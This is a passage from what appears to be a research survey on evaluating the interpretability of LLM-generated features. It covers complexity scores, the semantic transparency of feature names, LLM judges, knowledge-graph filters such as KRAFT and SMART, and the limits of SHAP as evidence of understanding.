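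Visible weights also made people worse at correcting a large error. The researchers included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it predicted too high a price. People who could see this weight stayed closer to the prediction than people who could not. In the fourth experiment, the difference almost disappeared when people were shown a note that the combination of rooms was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues concluded that the weights had probably overloaded people with information and distracted them from the apartment.

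These results matter for LLM generators that add dozens of columns. Scoring the complexity of each column does not account for the number of columns, so 46 simple products can all score well and still leave a reader worse off than two would.

### Whether people accept shorter rules

Fürnkranz and colleagues asked whether people find shorter rules more plausible. They generated pairs of rules, one short and one long, that were about equally general. The rules predicted a city's quality of life, a film's rating, a country's rate of traffic accidents, or whether a mushroom was poisonous.

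Two rules from the mushroom data cover about the same number of poisonous mushrooms, but one has a single condition and the other has five. The first predicts that a mushroom is poisonous if it smells foul, and it covers 2,160 poisonous mushrooms. The second requires a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring and a silky stalk above the ring, and it covers 2,192. Neither rule covers any edible mushrooms.

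Across five experiments, 390 people made 2,958 judgments. In the first, crowdworkers made 1,002 judgments about which rule in a pair was more plausible. They preferred longer rules for two of the four subjects, cities and mushrooms, and length made no significant difference for the other two, films and traffic. The correlation between length and preference (Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1) was 0.20 for cities and 0.37 for mushrooms.

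Fürnkranz and colleagues looked for explanations in research on cognitive biases. One candidate is the conjunction fallacy. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. 85% of participants chose the second option, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The extra detail made the second option fit Linda better, and people mistook the better fit for a higher probability. Extra conditions might make a rule more convincing in the same way.

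People may also misread the word "and". "He invited friends and colleagues" usually means that he invited both groups, so a rule with more conditions can seem to cover more cases when it covers fewer. In the second experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues screened out people who misread "and" this way. The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms, with a correlation of 0.28. However, the share of people who failed the initial quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms, so the remaining participants may have differed in other ways too.

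People in another experiment saw how many films each rule covered and how often it was right. Their preferences followed the success rate (a correlation of 0.24) but not the number of films, although a rate based on more films is more reliable. This bias can favor longer rules, which tend to cover fewer cases but are right more often.

People also tended to prefer a rule if at least one of its conditions seemed highly relevant, even if the others did not. The same could happen with composite features. A product of six columns might seem convincing because one of them records smoking, even if the other five make it almost impossible to interpret.

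Earlier studies of model size have produced conflicting results. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, Huysmans and others found that people were slower, less accurate and less confident with larger models. In a study by Allahyari and Lavesson, 100 students judged larger models easier to understand when the subject was labor, which they probably knew something about, and smaller models easier when it was contact lenses, which they probably did not. Kononenko found that medical experts rejected rules from a decision tree because they were too short. Fürnkranz and colleagues think the results differ partly because the studies measured different aspects of interpretability. In their own study, they did not test experts, and they chose subjects on which participants could understand the rules but not reliably check them.

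### What a complexity score can stand in for

The evidence best supports using a complexity score as a rough guide to how long a careful reader will need to work through a feature's definition. Even this use is partly an extrapolation, because most of the studies did not test individual features. Lage, Narayanan and Fürnkranz and their colleagues all used rules, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used whole linear models. Only Yadav and colleagues tested individual features, and they did not compare their weights with a complexity score. Length may slow readers more in a formula than in a set of rules, because they can skip a rule that doesn't apply but have to work through every part of a formula.

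The usual counts also don't reflect how much some kinds of complexity slow people down. For example, node count includes height twice in weight / (height × height), but repetition had little effect on how quickly people worked with rules. New intermediate concepts slowed them down a lot, and no standard count treats these separately. A developer who wants to predict reading time could count the definitions a reader has to look up as well as the nodes.

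A complexity score is a weaker guide to accuracy, which also depends on the task and the time available. Virgolin and colleagues fitted a score to quiz answers that comes closer to measuring accuracy than node count does, but it combines correctness with confidence. None of the scores is a good guide to whether people will accept a rule, since people had no preference for shorter rules on two subjects and preferred longer ones on the other two.

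A simple formula can also remove information that experts want. Zytek and colleagues worked with six clinicians, who had an average of 17.5 years' experience, on predicting complications after heart surgery. The clinicians found some features that summarized a patient's recorded signals, such as the average pulse, harder to interpret than the signals themselves. An average is one of the simplest formulas a generator can produce, but it doesn't show whether the pulse was steady or swung between extremes.

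## Semantic transparency of names and descriptions

People who use a model often see only the names of its features. Semantic transparency is how well the intended reader can work out what a feature is from its name or description alone. Complexity scores don't measure this. Methods for measuring it come from research on diagrams and compound words, and work for feature names with a few changes.

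### Transparent, opaque and misleading names

Software engineers draw diagrams to discuss a planned system with its future users, who often can't read them. Caire, Genon and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Notation Design 2.0*, studied the symbols in these diagrams. They used a definition by Daniel Moody, one of the co-authors: semantic transparency is "the extent to which a novice reader can infer the meaning" of a symbol from its appearance. They treat it as a scale from −1 to 1:

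- Transparent symbols have positive values. A stick figure that stands for a person is an example.
- Opaque symbols are near zero. A rectangle that stands for a class of software objects gives no hint of its meaning, so readers have to memorize it.
- Perverse symbols have negative values because they suggest the wrong meaning, such as a red hexagon that stands for "start".

Feature names vary in the same way, from transparent ("age") to opaque ("x12"). Names can also mislead. One of the columns that Balek and colleagues had an LLM fill in for research abstracts is called "grammar", and it equals 1 if the abstract contains grammatical errors and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who sees "grammar = 1" could easily think the grammar is good.

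Transparency is easy to confuse with three other properties:

- Simplicity depends on the computation. A credit score takes a complicated formula, but most borrowers know roughly what the name refers to.
- Familiarity depends on whether readers have seen the words before. Everyone knows the words "risk" and "composite", but MULTI_AXIS_RISK_COMPOSITE doesn't reveal what the code combines.
- Truth depends on whether the name matches the computation. By Moody's definition a misleading name is not transparent, because readers infer the wrong meaning. However, people who see only the name can't know this, and may rate it as perfectly clear.

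### Matching symbols to their meanings

Experts often judge transparency themselves. In *Visual syntax does matter*, Moody, Heymans and Matulevičius (2010) judged almost all the symbols in i*, a notation for diagrams of people's goals and tasks, to be opaque. They designed a new set that they considered transparent. Caire and colleagues, including Moody and Heymans, then tested both sets, and two more that students had drawn, on other students who had never seen i*.

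The 65 students each saw one set of nine symbols. Each page showed a symbol above a list of all nine concepts and their definitions, and the students picked the concept they thought the symbol stood for. Random guessing would be right 11% of the time.

| Symbols | Average share of correct answers | Average transparency coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Original i* symbols | 17% | −0.07 |
| Experts' new symbols | 39% | 0.26 |
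| Students' most common drawings | 67% | 0.57 |
| Students' favorite drawings | 42% | 0.34 |

Only the most common drawings reached 67%, the threshold that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets for public symbols.

The coefficient in the last column shows whether a symbol is misleading as well as unclear:

coefficient = (votes for the most popular answer − votes expected by chance) / (all votes − votes expected by chance)

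The coefficient is positive if the most popular answer is correct and negative if it is wrong. For example, 18 students saw the original symbol for "actor", so each of the nine concepts would get two votes by chance. Only two students chose "actor", and the symbol's coefficient was −0.31, which means that seven chose the same wrong concept, since (7 − 2) / (18 − 2) = 0.31.

The coefficient can be positive even when most people did not understand the symbol. The students' favorite drawing for "belief" had a coefficient of 0.23, although 11 of the 16 students who saw it answered incorrectly. Anyone who uses this test for feature names should also report the share of correct answers.

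The experts were right that their new symbols were transparent on average, but two of the nine had negative coefficients. An expert review of feature names could miss similar problems, because people who know what a symbol or name means find it hard to imagine not knowing.

Readers can also learn opaque symbols. Another 83 students studied the meanings before the test and made errors on only 16% of the original symbols and 3% of the most common drawings. A symbol's transparency accounted for 43% of the variation in how accurately people recognized it. Short explanations of why the experts had chosen each new symbol cut the errors on that set by more than half. Transparent names may therefore matter most to people who rarely use a model. For everyone else, a note on why a feature has its name might help almost as much as a better name.

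### Rating how well a word reveals its meaning

Psychologists measure the transparency of compound words by asking people to rate it. "Schoolyard" is transparent because it means roughly what "school" and "yard" suggest, while "butterfly" is less so because it has little to do with butter. *LADEC* (Gagné, Spalding and Schmidtke, 2019) reports ratings from 1,772 native speakers for more than 8,000 English compounds, with 21 to 44 people rating each word.

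Participants first used a slider from "not very predictable" to "very predictable" to answer questions such as "How predictable is the meaning of *flowerbed* from the meaning of *flower* and *bed*?" They then rated how much of its own meaning each part keeps in the whole word, from none to all. The slider started in the middle, so the researchers excluded anyone who left it there for more than 100 words.

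To check agreement, Gagné and colleagues split the raters into two halves and correlated the average ratings from each half. For the whole words, the correlations were between 0.84 and 0.91.

The questions about parts and wholes measure different things. Chen, Chersoni and colleagues (2026), in *The Multidimensional Nature of Semantic Transparency in a Cross-Linguistic Perspective*, asked 20 people to rate 2,675 Chinese compounds in a similar way, on a scale from 0 to 5. When they combined these ratings with computer estimates, they found separate factors for how much each part contributes and how predictable the whole is. Feature names often have several parts too. Readers of "income_change_3m", for example, might understand "income" and "change" but not know whether "3m" means three months or three million, and a single rating for the whole name wouldn't show which part to fix.

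The two fields also test people with different knowledge. Caire and colleagues' participants had to guess what a symbol meant, but most people who rate "flowerbed" already know what a flowerbed is, so they judge how well the word fits a meaning they know. Both situations occur with features. A doctor may see a feature's name for the first time, while a developer who reviews the name has already read the formula.

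### Running a rating for features

Neither procedure transfers to features unchanged, because a feature can have a name, a description, a formula and example values. What raters see determines what their answers can show:

| Raters see | Example question | What the answers can show |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | What do you think this column measures? | Whether the name leads readers to the right idea |
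| Name and description | How well can you tell what this column measures? | Whether the text seems clear |
| Name and definition | How well does the name fit this definition? | Whether the name suits the computation |
| Name, description and example values | Is a value of 31 high or low? | Whether readers can interpret the numbers |

A different group of people should see each version, since anyone who has read the definition can no longer judge the name alone. In the third version, the definition has to come from the code, because a definition that an LLM wrote from the name will match the name even if both are wrong.

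The raters should resemble the feature's intended readers. Caire and colleagues recruited business students to stand in for business users, and considered IT students unsuitable because they knew too much. Similarly, doctors rather than data scientists should rate the features of a hospital model. If a model has several kinds of readers, each group needs its own score, because an average could hide the fact that doctors understand a name and patients don't.

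The scale needs clear labels at both ends, such as 0 for "I can't tell what this is" and 5 for "I could explain this to a colleague". It also needs to separate good names from very good ones, which is hard when the average rating is close to the maximum. The words in Chen and colleagues' study, for example, averaged 4.33 out of 5 for predictability. Including a few names known to be bad, such as "x12", would show whether people use the whole scale.

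Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if raters agree perfectly and 0 if they agree no more than by chance. Alpha was about 0.84 for all three questions. Raters can agree perfectly and still be wrong, as they would be if they all thought a high MULTI_AXIS_RISK_COMPOSITE meant high risk.

A control with shuffled names can show whether raters pay attention to meaning. The researcher pairs some names with the wrong definitions and checks that the ratings fall. Raters must see both the name and the definition, because they can't tell from the name alone that it was swapped.

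Gagné and colleagues' data include something close to this control. Some compounds can be split in the wrong place, such as "gravestone" into "graves" and "tone". On a scale of 0 to 100, the wrong splits had an average predictability of 21.8, compared with 61.9 for the correct ones. Raters still gave the first part of the wrong splits an average of 55.7, because words like "graves" are still related to the compound's meaning. Names swapped between similar features may also seem to fit. A developer could therefore use two controls, one that swaps unrelated names and a harder one that swaps similar names, such as "household_income" and "household_size".

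*A technique for evaluating and improving the semantic transparency of modeling language notations* proposes repeatedly testing and improving diagram symbols. The same approach would suit feature names, as long as new people test the revised names.

### Why people's favorites can work less well

Opinion ratings are quick to collect, but people don't always predict well what others will understand, as Caire and colleagues' two sets of student drawings show. For the first set, 104 students drew a symbol for each of the nine concepts. The researchers grouped similar drawings and took an example from the largest group for each concept to form the set of most common drawings. For the second set, 30 other students looked at examples from all the groups and chose the one they thought best conveyed each concept.

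People understood the most common drawings 67% of the time and the favorites 42%, although Caire and colleagues had expected the favorites to work best. They suggest that familiarity and looks may have influenced the students' choices.

The students who chose the favorites also had an easier task than the people who later had to interpret those drawings. The students had the concept's name and definition at the top of the screen, so they could see how a drawing related to a meaning they already knew. Developers have the same advantage when they review the names an LLM has given its features. Once they have read that a column divides debt by income, "leverage_idx" may seem an obvious name for it.

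The size of the gap is uncertain, partly because each set had only 16 readers. The two sets also contained the same drawing for three of the nine concepts, and even those drawings had different shares of correct answers in the two groups, so some of the gap must come from chance or from the other drawings in each set. After people had studied the meanings, the two sets no longer differed significantly.

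The drawing exercise also suggests a way to find better names. Developers could give a feature's definition to 30 of its intended readers, ask each to name it, and take the most common answer. They could then test this name by asking other people to match names to definitions. Agreement might be modest, because the most common type of drawing for each of the nine concepts came from more than 30% of the students but never from a majority.

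Matching tests have a weakness too, because the result depends on which wrong answers are offered. If only one definition in the list mentions money, readers will match it to "financial_stress", even if that definition is a poor measure of stress. The test is much more informative if the list includes definitions that readers might mistakenly think the name refers to.

### LLMs as judges of names and descriptions

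An LLM judge is a language model that rates features or explanations in place of people. It can rate thousands of descriptions cheaply, but its ratings are useful only if they match those of the intended readers.

*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested such a judge on a related task. For each of 712 excerpts from interviews with eight mathematics teachers, five LLMs each wrote one sentence on what the speaker was trying to express. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then scored all 3,560 sentences on criteria including faithfulness, correctness and coherence. Four trained people rated a sample of 60 for accuracy, nuance and coherence, with three rating each sentence.

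The human raters agreed only moderately, so a judge that disagrees with one of them is not necessarily wrong. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.49 to 0.55 for a single rater and 0.74 to 0.78 for the average of three.

The judge and the people ranked the five LLMs somewhat similarly, with a correlation of 0.60, but this is not statistically significant with only five models. Both put the same two models at the bottom, but people preferred GPT-5.1 and the judge preferred Qwen 3. Their average scores for the models differed by 0.91 points on a five-point scale.

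For individual sentences, the judge's coherence score was almost useless, because 59 of the 60 sentences got full marks. Its other scores differed from people's in two main ways:

- It gave top marks to sentences that stayed close to the topic but added little. In one excerpt, a speaker began, "So we're talking about a PD that". An LLM wrote that the interviewee was discussing professional development. The judge gave this 5 out of 5 for correctness, but people gave it an average of 2.44 because the speaker was only changing the subject.
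- It marked down reasonable inferences. When a speaker said, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", an LLM wrote that the interviewer was astonished. People gave this 4.89, while the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because it added information that the speaker had not explicitly stated.

In a third case, a speaker said, "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay", and an LLM wrote that the speaker was describing extensive experience as an educator. The judge rated this 5 for faithfulness, while people rated it 2.22. Han and colleagues count it as another sentence that is close to the source but says little. But the quoted words don't mention extensive experience, so the judge may also have missed an unsupported claim.

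Similar errors could occur with features. A judge might give top marks to a description that repeats the column names, such as "combines age, maximum heart rate and Oldpeak", although it explains nothing. The judge might also penalize a description that calls 220 − Age − MaxHR the shortfall from the expected maximum heart rate, because no expected maximum appears in the formula, even though a cardiologist would find that inference the most useful.

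Han and colleagues recommend using a judge to rule out weak models and people to choose between the rest. Their judge dates from 2024, and newer models may do better. The study can't show whether judges favor longer text, since every response was supposed to be a single sentence. It also can't show whether they favor their own writing, since none of the five LLMs came from Anthropic, which makes Claude. To test for these preferences, developers could have the judge score a short and a long description with the same content, or compare its scores for its own descriptions and another model's after people have rated both equally clear. They should also vary the order of the descriptions. Han and colleagues cite research in which LLM judges of computer code were sensitive to order and gave inconsistent results.

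An LLM is also a poor substitute for a novice because it may recognize abbreviations from public datasets, including ones no patient or borrower would understand. Chen and colleagues gave three LLMs the same questions as their human raters and told the LLMs to answer as native Chinese speakers. Researchers can similarly prompt an LLM to answer as a borrower, but it may still recognize the abbreviation. Its ratings need to be checked against those of real borrowers, and against shuffled names, before anyone relies on them.

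### Three difficult names

The name log(humidity) passes almost any test of transparency because it contains its own formula. Zytek and colleagues count it as readable but not necessarily understandable. The natural logarithm is about 3.9 at 50% humidity and about 3.2 at 25%, but few people would know from those values that the humidity had halved. The name also doesn't specify the base of the logarithm, and in base 10 the first value would be 1.7. People could easily match this name to its definition and still be unable to say whether 3.9 is humid. Asking them about example values would reveal the problem, and showing the humidity as a percentage would solve it.

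Whether an abbreviation is readable depends on the reader. Zytek and colleagues consider "cm" readable for people who know the unit, but not "M_miss_DOB", which means that the mother's date of birth is missing. Expertise in the subject doesn't always help. The heart disease data in an earlier example has a column called "Oldpeak". Data scientists who have worked with this well-known dataset may recognize the name, while a cardiologist would expect the measurement to be called "ST depression". Developers could therefore rate the name higher than the experts who have to use it would.

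The hardest case is a feature with a clear name that doesn't match what it measures. Suppose an LLM creates a column called "financial_stress" and calculates it as the loan amount divided by the number of months to repay it. Ignoring interest, this is the monthly repayment. A borrower who earns $10,000 a month and repays $2,000 gets a value of 2,000. Another who earns $1,000 and repays $600 gets only 600, despite spending 60% of their income on the loan, compared with 20% for the first.

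People who see only the name will probably rate it highly because the idea of financial stress is familiar. Adding a description such as "captures the borrower's repayment burden" could raise the rating further. A matching test would reveal the error if the options included both the actual formula and the repayment divided by income. Most readers would probably choose the second, which would give the name a negative coefficient.

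Often it is less clear whether a name is wrong. Balek and colleagues compared an LLM's ratings of abstracts for "accessibility" with the SMOG index, a readability formula based on the number of long words per sentence. They expected more accessible abstracts to have a lower index, which means they require less education to read. Instead, the two were weakly positively correlated (0.115). The researchers think this is because their prompt asked about clear language and how easily the abstract conveys its main points, not about word length. "Accessibility" is a reasonable name for either quantity, so readers need the description to know which one is meant.

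### What studies of LLM feature generators have asked people

Two studies described earlier asked people about features that LLMs had generated, but neither measured transparency. In a survey by Balek and colleagues, 41 people each read a short description of a dataset and a prediction task, then rated 20 features from "not relevant" to "relevant". Of the 100 features rated, 27 averaged at least 4 out of 5, and only four averaged below 2.

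These ratings show that people found the features sensible for the task, but not that they knew what the features measured. For example, people might rate "financial_stress" as highly relevant to loan repayment because they misunderstand it, and rate it lower after seeing the formula.

Li and colleagues studied 31 machine learning engineers, researchers and graduate students who worked with an LLM to create features for predicting airline passengers' satisfaction. In two of the three versions of the system, participants sometimes saw a pair of proposed features and chose the more promising one. In the third, they told the LLM what to create. Afterwards, all participants rated their mental workload, satisfaction, and trust in the system. People who used the researchers' method finished faster and reported less mental workload than either of the other groups.

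None of these questions tested whether participants understood the features they were choosing between. Less effort could mean that the features were clearer, that the system asked fewer questions, or that people chose by name without reading the code. In separate experiments, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between features in place of a human expert. This measures how useful such choices are to the system, but not whether a person could have understood the options.

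Either study could have measured understanding by adding one question. After someone rated a feature or chose it from a pair, the researchers could have shown them two rows of data and asked which had the higher value for that feature. For "financial_stress", anyone who relied on the name would have picked the borrower who spends 60% of their income on the loan, and been wrong.

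## Mapping a feature to raw data, domain concepts and the prediction target

Even when a feature has a clear name, readers have to connect it to its source data, ideas they already have, and the outcome the model predicts. Making these connections, which is called relationship mapping, helps them understand where the feature's values came from and why a model should use them. People can do it by hand, and two systems from 2024 automate part of it to judge whether each generated feature is interpretable.

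### Three mappings for body mass index

Suppose that body mass index is one of the features in a model that predicts diabetes. Each mapping tells a doctor something different about it:

| Mapping | Body mass index | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| To source data (lineage) | Weight in kilograms and height in metres, both measured at a clinic visit | The code and a record of how the data were prepared |
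| To a domain concept | A standard measure of weight for height, with 25 as the usual threshold for overweight | An expert, a textbook or a database of concepts |
| To the prediction target | People with a higher index more often have diabetes | Data on who has diabetes, and a plausible reason for the link |

A feature can have some of these mappings and lack others. In the public diabetes dataset mentioned earlier, body mass index lacks only the mapping to raw data, because the source columns are missing. Cholesterol × MaxHR / 10000 maps clearly to raw data but matches no medical concept. The missing dates of birth in the child-welfare model also mapped clearly to raw data, but had no believable link to the risk of abuse.

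Lineage is the easiest mapping to automate, because a program can read the source columns and operations from the code. A full lineage also includes any processing done before the formula ran. If a patient's height was missing and the software filled in the average, the resulting body mass index is partly a guess, but a reader can't tell that from the feature's name or formula.

For an attribute that an LLM extracts from text, the lineage consists of the passage, the attribute's definition and the model that applied it. Details of the labelling can get lost. In Barlier and Skrlj's system, the labelling model returns each value with a confidence score between 0 and 1, but the program then deletes the score, so someone who traces a label back to its text can't see it.

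### KRAFT's yes-or-no test

To connect features to concepts automatically, a program needs a store of concepts, such as a knowledge graph, which is a database of concepts and the relations between them. For example, a knowledge graph could record that body mass index is a health measurement, depends on weight and height, and is measured in kg/m².

Bouadi, Alavi and colleagues (2024) describe KRAFT, a system that uses a knowledge graph to filter features, in *A Report on Leveraging Knowlegde Graphs for Interpretable Feature Generation*. They call a feature interpretable if experts in the subject can understand it and connect it with what they know. KRAFT's generator learns by trial and error which transformations, such as logarithms, divisions and grouped averages, to apply to the columns. A reasoner, a program that draws logical conclusions from the graph, then removes the features it classes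 as non-interpretable. KRAFT trains a predictive model on the remaining features and rewards the generator if performance improves.

The reasoner gives each feature a 1 or a 0, and the final set has to satisfy a strict condition: the product of all its values must be 1. A single 0 makes the product 0, so every feature has to pass. The reasoner decides as follows:

- If the graph's rules imply that a feature is non-interpretable, remove it.
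- If the graph has too little information to decide, look up the feature's unit, and remove the feature if the unit is unknown.
- If the graph doesn't cover the feature at all, keep it.

One rule is that adding two quantities in different units gives a non-interpretable result. This excludes weight plus height, even if it would improve the predictions. Another rule forbids adding temperatures. A third forbids summing stock levels over time, because a shop with 100 boxes on Monday and the same 100 on Tuesday does not have 200 boxes.

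The rule about units excludes some meaningless features but not all of them. It allows income plus debt because both are in dollars, although the sum has no obvious meaning. KRAFT's published rule covers only addition, but the same rule for subtraction would reject the heart disease formula 220 − Age − MaxHR, which a cardiologist could recognize, because it mixes years with beats per minute. The formula makes sense only on the assumption that maximum heart rate falls by one beat per minute with each year of age.

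Bouadi and colleagues chose to keep features that aren't in the graph so that KRAFT would still predict well in subjects the graph covers poorly. They point out that the less the graph contains about a subject, the fewer features KRAFT removes. With no graph at all, it only maximizes predictive performance. KRAFT can therefore keep a feature either because it passed the test or because there was nothing to test it against. The paper doesn't report how many features fell into each group.

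The boundary between the last two steps is also unclear. Cholesterol × MaxHR is in milligrams per decilitre times beats per minute. KRAFT should remove the feature if its unit counts as unknown, but keep it if the feature counts as outside the graph. Bouadi and colleagues recommend measuring how well the graph covers a dataset before using KRAFT, and adding to the graph if necessary.

### SMART's score along the derivation path

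*A Report on Semantic-Guided RL for Interpretable Feature Engineering* (Bouadi, Alavi and colleagues, 2024) describes SMART, in which the same team replaced the yes-or-no answer with a score from 0 to 1. SMART first uses the knowledge graph to derive features that match known concepts, such as the day, month and year from a date, or energy from mass and velocity. It then combines the columns into further features by trial and error, as KRAFT does.

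SMART stores the results in a second graph, where each node is a feature and each link is the transformation that produced it. This graph is a record of lineage, and SMART uses it to calculate how far a new feature is from known concepts:

path score = score of the transformation × score of its least interpretable input

feature score = highest path score

The following example uses invented weights. Suppose that weight and height are known concepts with a score of 1, that squaring has a score of 0.9, and that division has a score of 0.8. Body mass index then gets 0.72:

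height² = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

weight / height² = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

The second line uses 0.9 because height² is the less interpretable of the two inputs. A program could also divide weight by height twice, which would give 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. SMART uses the higher-scoring path, so the score stays at 0.72. Complexity scores change when someone writes the same formula differently. SMART reduces this problem, but only if the graph contains both derivations and links them to the same feature.

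If the knowledge graph already contains body mass index, the feature needs no derivation and its score would be 1, assuming that known concepts get the maximum, which the paper doesn't specify. Weight divided by the square of age has the same structure as body mass index and would also get 0.72, unless a rule about units excluded it. SMART's main advantage over a complexity score is that it can separate the two features if the graph contains only one of them.

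Because the score uses the least interpretable input, one opaque column limits the score of everything built from it, but additional opaque columns make no difference. With the same weights, a ratio of two columns gets 0.24 whether both score 0.3 or one scores 0.3 and the other is perfectly clear.

### Problems with the two designs

Bouadi and colleagues don't list SMART's weights for the transformations or explain how they chose them. These choices matter because lowering the weight for division from 0.8 to 0.5, for example, would lower the score for body mass index from 0.72 to 0.45. Without the weights, other researchers can't recalculate the scores or check them against people's performance, as they can with the formula that Virgolin and colleagues fitted to quiz answers.

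SMART also adds up the scores of all the generated features:

objective = λ × predictive performance + (1 − λ) × sum of interpretability scores

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two goals. Because no score is negative, an extra feature cannot lower the sum. Three clear features that score 0.9 each sum to 2.7, while ten obscure features that score 0.3 each sum to 3. If both sets predict equally well, SMART's objective favors the obscure ones.

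The sum of the feature scores can also outweigh predictive performance. With λ at 0.5, adding a feature that scores 0.3 raises the objective by 0.15. Performance would have to rise from 0.5 to 0.8, on a scale that ends at 1, to have the same effect. Rewarding extra features also conflicts with the results of the apartment price experiments described earlier, in which people who could see a model's weights predicted its output better with two features than with eight. Averaging the scores would remove the reward for simply adding features. KRAFT avoids the problem by using a product, which extra features can't raise above 1.

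Both systems depend on what the knowledge graph contains, but gaps in the graph have opposite effects. KRAFT becomes more lenient because it keeps features that it can't check. SMART can become stricter, as when the score for body mass index falls from 1 to 0.72 because the graph lacks that concept. Scores based on different graphs are therefore not comparable, and adding a concept to a graph can raise a feature's score without making the feature clearer to readers.

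A particular reader may also not know a concept that is in the graph. A medical graph would contain "ST depression", which cardiologists understand but most patients don't. *Interpretable Feature Engineering for Structured Data* (Bouadi, 2024) leaves measures that account for the user's profile to future work.

The same paper introduces ReaGen, in which several LLMs propose features and explain why each is useful. KRAFT's reasoner then filters the features, but the paper doesn't describe a step that compares each feature with its explanation. A column called "financial_stress" that divides a loan by the number of months to repay it could pass the filter as an amount in dollars per month, even if its explanation names the wrong concept.

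KRAFT and SMART require the transformations that produced a feature, so they can't be applied to a unit in a neural network. *Using Knowledge Graphs to Measure and Characterize the Interpretability of Deep Learning Interpretations* proposes a method that starts from the inputs instead. It builds a decision tree that uses properties from a knowledge graph to predict which inputs have the feature. For a unit whose activation rises on the names of months, the tree might only need to check whether the input is a month. The tree serves as an approximate definition of the feature, and its accuracy is the feature's interpretability score with respect to that graph.

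Accuracy can be misleading if the feature is rare. If a unit is active for 5% of inputs, a tree that always predicts "inactive" is 95% accurate but doesn't show what activates the unit. Researchers can avoid this by testing the tree on equal numbers of active and inactive inputs.

### Why predictive importance is not understanding

Bouadi and colleagues tested the interpretability of KRAFT's features without asking anyone outside the team to rate them. In their first test, they combined each dataset's original columns with an equal number of generated features and measured how important each was to a random forest, a model made of many decision trees. The generated features were more important, and the team concluded that this validated "the effectiveness of KRAFT in generating interpretable features".

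KRAFT's designers also compared its ten most important features on three datasets with those of mCAFE, a generator that doesn't use a knowledge graph. KRAFT's features for New York taxi rides included IS_RUSH_HOUR and DAYS_TO_HOLIDAY. They judged KRAFT's features easy to read and mCAFE's hard for experts to understand. They may well be right, but they were judging their own system and knew which features it had produced.

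For this comparison they used SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a common method that takes the difference between a model's prediction for one case and its average prediction, and divides that difference among the features. Each feature's share is an estimate of how much adding it changes the prediction, averaged over every order in which the features could be added.

Suppose a model with two features predicts an average diabetes risk of 30%, and a risk of 50% for one patient. With only the patient's body mass index, the prediction would be 40%, and with only their age it would be 35%. Body mass index therefore adds 10 percentage points if it comes first and 15 if it comes after age, so its SHAP value is the average, 12.5. Age adds 5 or 10, so its value is 7.5. Together they account for the difference of 20 points. To rank features for a whole dataset, researchers usually average each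 feature's absolute SHAP values over all cases.

SHAP measures how much a model relies on a feature, not how well people understand it. If a developer renames body mass index "x12", every SHAP value stays the same, but a doctor can no longer tell what the feature is. SHAP also describes the model's predictions, not the actual outcomes, so a feature can have a high value because the model relies on it by mistake.

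A feature can also rank as important because it closely matches the prediction target, as one of KRAFT's taxi features seems to. The task was to predict how long a ride would take, and the paper lists the duration between the pickup and drop-off times among the most important features. Taken literally, that duration is the target. On this dataset the models scored only 0.55 to 0.59, where 1 is perfect, so the feature was probably not an exact copy of the target, but the paper doesn't explain how it differed.

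In the SMART paper, Bouadi and colleagues again take high SHAP values as validation that the features are interpretable. Abhyankar and colleagues also use SHAP in their "Interpretability Analysis" of LLM-FE, where 16.67% of the generated features ranked among the ten most important and 62.96% among the top 50. They correctly conclude that many of the features contribute to the predictions, but these figures don't show whether anyone could understand the features.

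Abhyankar and colleagues also describe some features as interpretable because they draw on medical knowledge. One of these, "Log_Cholesterol", has the same problem as log(humidity). A doctor would recognize 240 mg/dL as high, but might not recognize its logarithm, 5.48.

Barlier and Skrlj make the strongest claim, that their method guarantees an interpretable account of each prediction. They support it with SHAP rankings in which an LLM-generated feature came first on all three datasets. The top feature for predicting whether crowdfunding projects would succeed was "sem_specificity_of_core_noun", which sorts project titles by how specific their main noun is. Its average SHAP value was more than nine times that of the next feature.

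The description gives "dictionary, guide, album, ball, economy, or art" as examples of main nouns, but it doesn't assign any of them to one of the six possible values. A reader can't tell whether "album" counts as "moderately_specific_core_noun" or "broad_category_noun". A person would therefore find it hard to work out the value of the model's most important feature for a new title.

Its high rank also doesn't mean that predictions would be much worse without it. SHAP divides credit among the features in one trained model and doesn't measure how well a model trained without one of them would do. Adding ten LLM features to the original columns raised the ROC AUC from 0.744 to 0.764.

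Barlier and Skrlj have a point about individual predictions. Models commonly represent text as an embedding, a long list of numbers, and SHAP can then attribute a prediction only to something like "Dimension 14". With their features, SHAP can attribute a prediction that a book review is helpful to the review's engagement with ideas, the depth of its inspection of the book, and its five-star rating. The usefulness of this explanation depends on whether the features' names and definitions are right. In the published example, the depth of inspection has the value "deep", which is not one of the five values in the feature's definition.

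### How stable LLMs are when they link variables to a target

A number from SHAP doesn't explain why a feature should be related to the target, so many generators ask an LLM for a reason. The reason is more useful if the LLM gives consistent and correct answers about the data. Lim and Yoon (2025), in *Multi-level Diagnosis and Evaluation for Robust Tabular Feature Engineering*, tested this with GPT-3.5-Turbo and five smaller models on eight datasets, including one on diabetes. They asked each model for three things and compared the answers with statistics from the data:

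- **Key variables:** The model ranks the columns by importance. The correct ones are those with the largest covariance with the target, a measure of how strongly two quantities vary together.
- **Relationships:** The model states whether each key variable has a positive or negative relationship with the target. For example, high glucose goes with diabetes, so the relationship is positive.
- **Decision boundaries:** The model gives a cut-off for each key variable, such as a glucose level of 100. The correct cut-off is the one that best separates the two classes.

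The prompt uses the term "causal relationship", but the correct answer is only the sign of the covariance. A positive sign means that higher values tend to occur with the outcome, not that they cause it. The sign also can't describe a more complicated pattern, such as a risk that is high at both ends of the scale and low in the middle.

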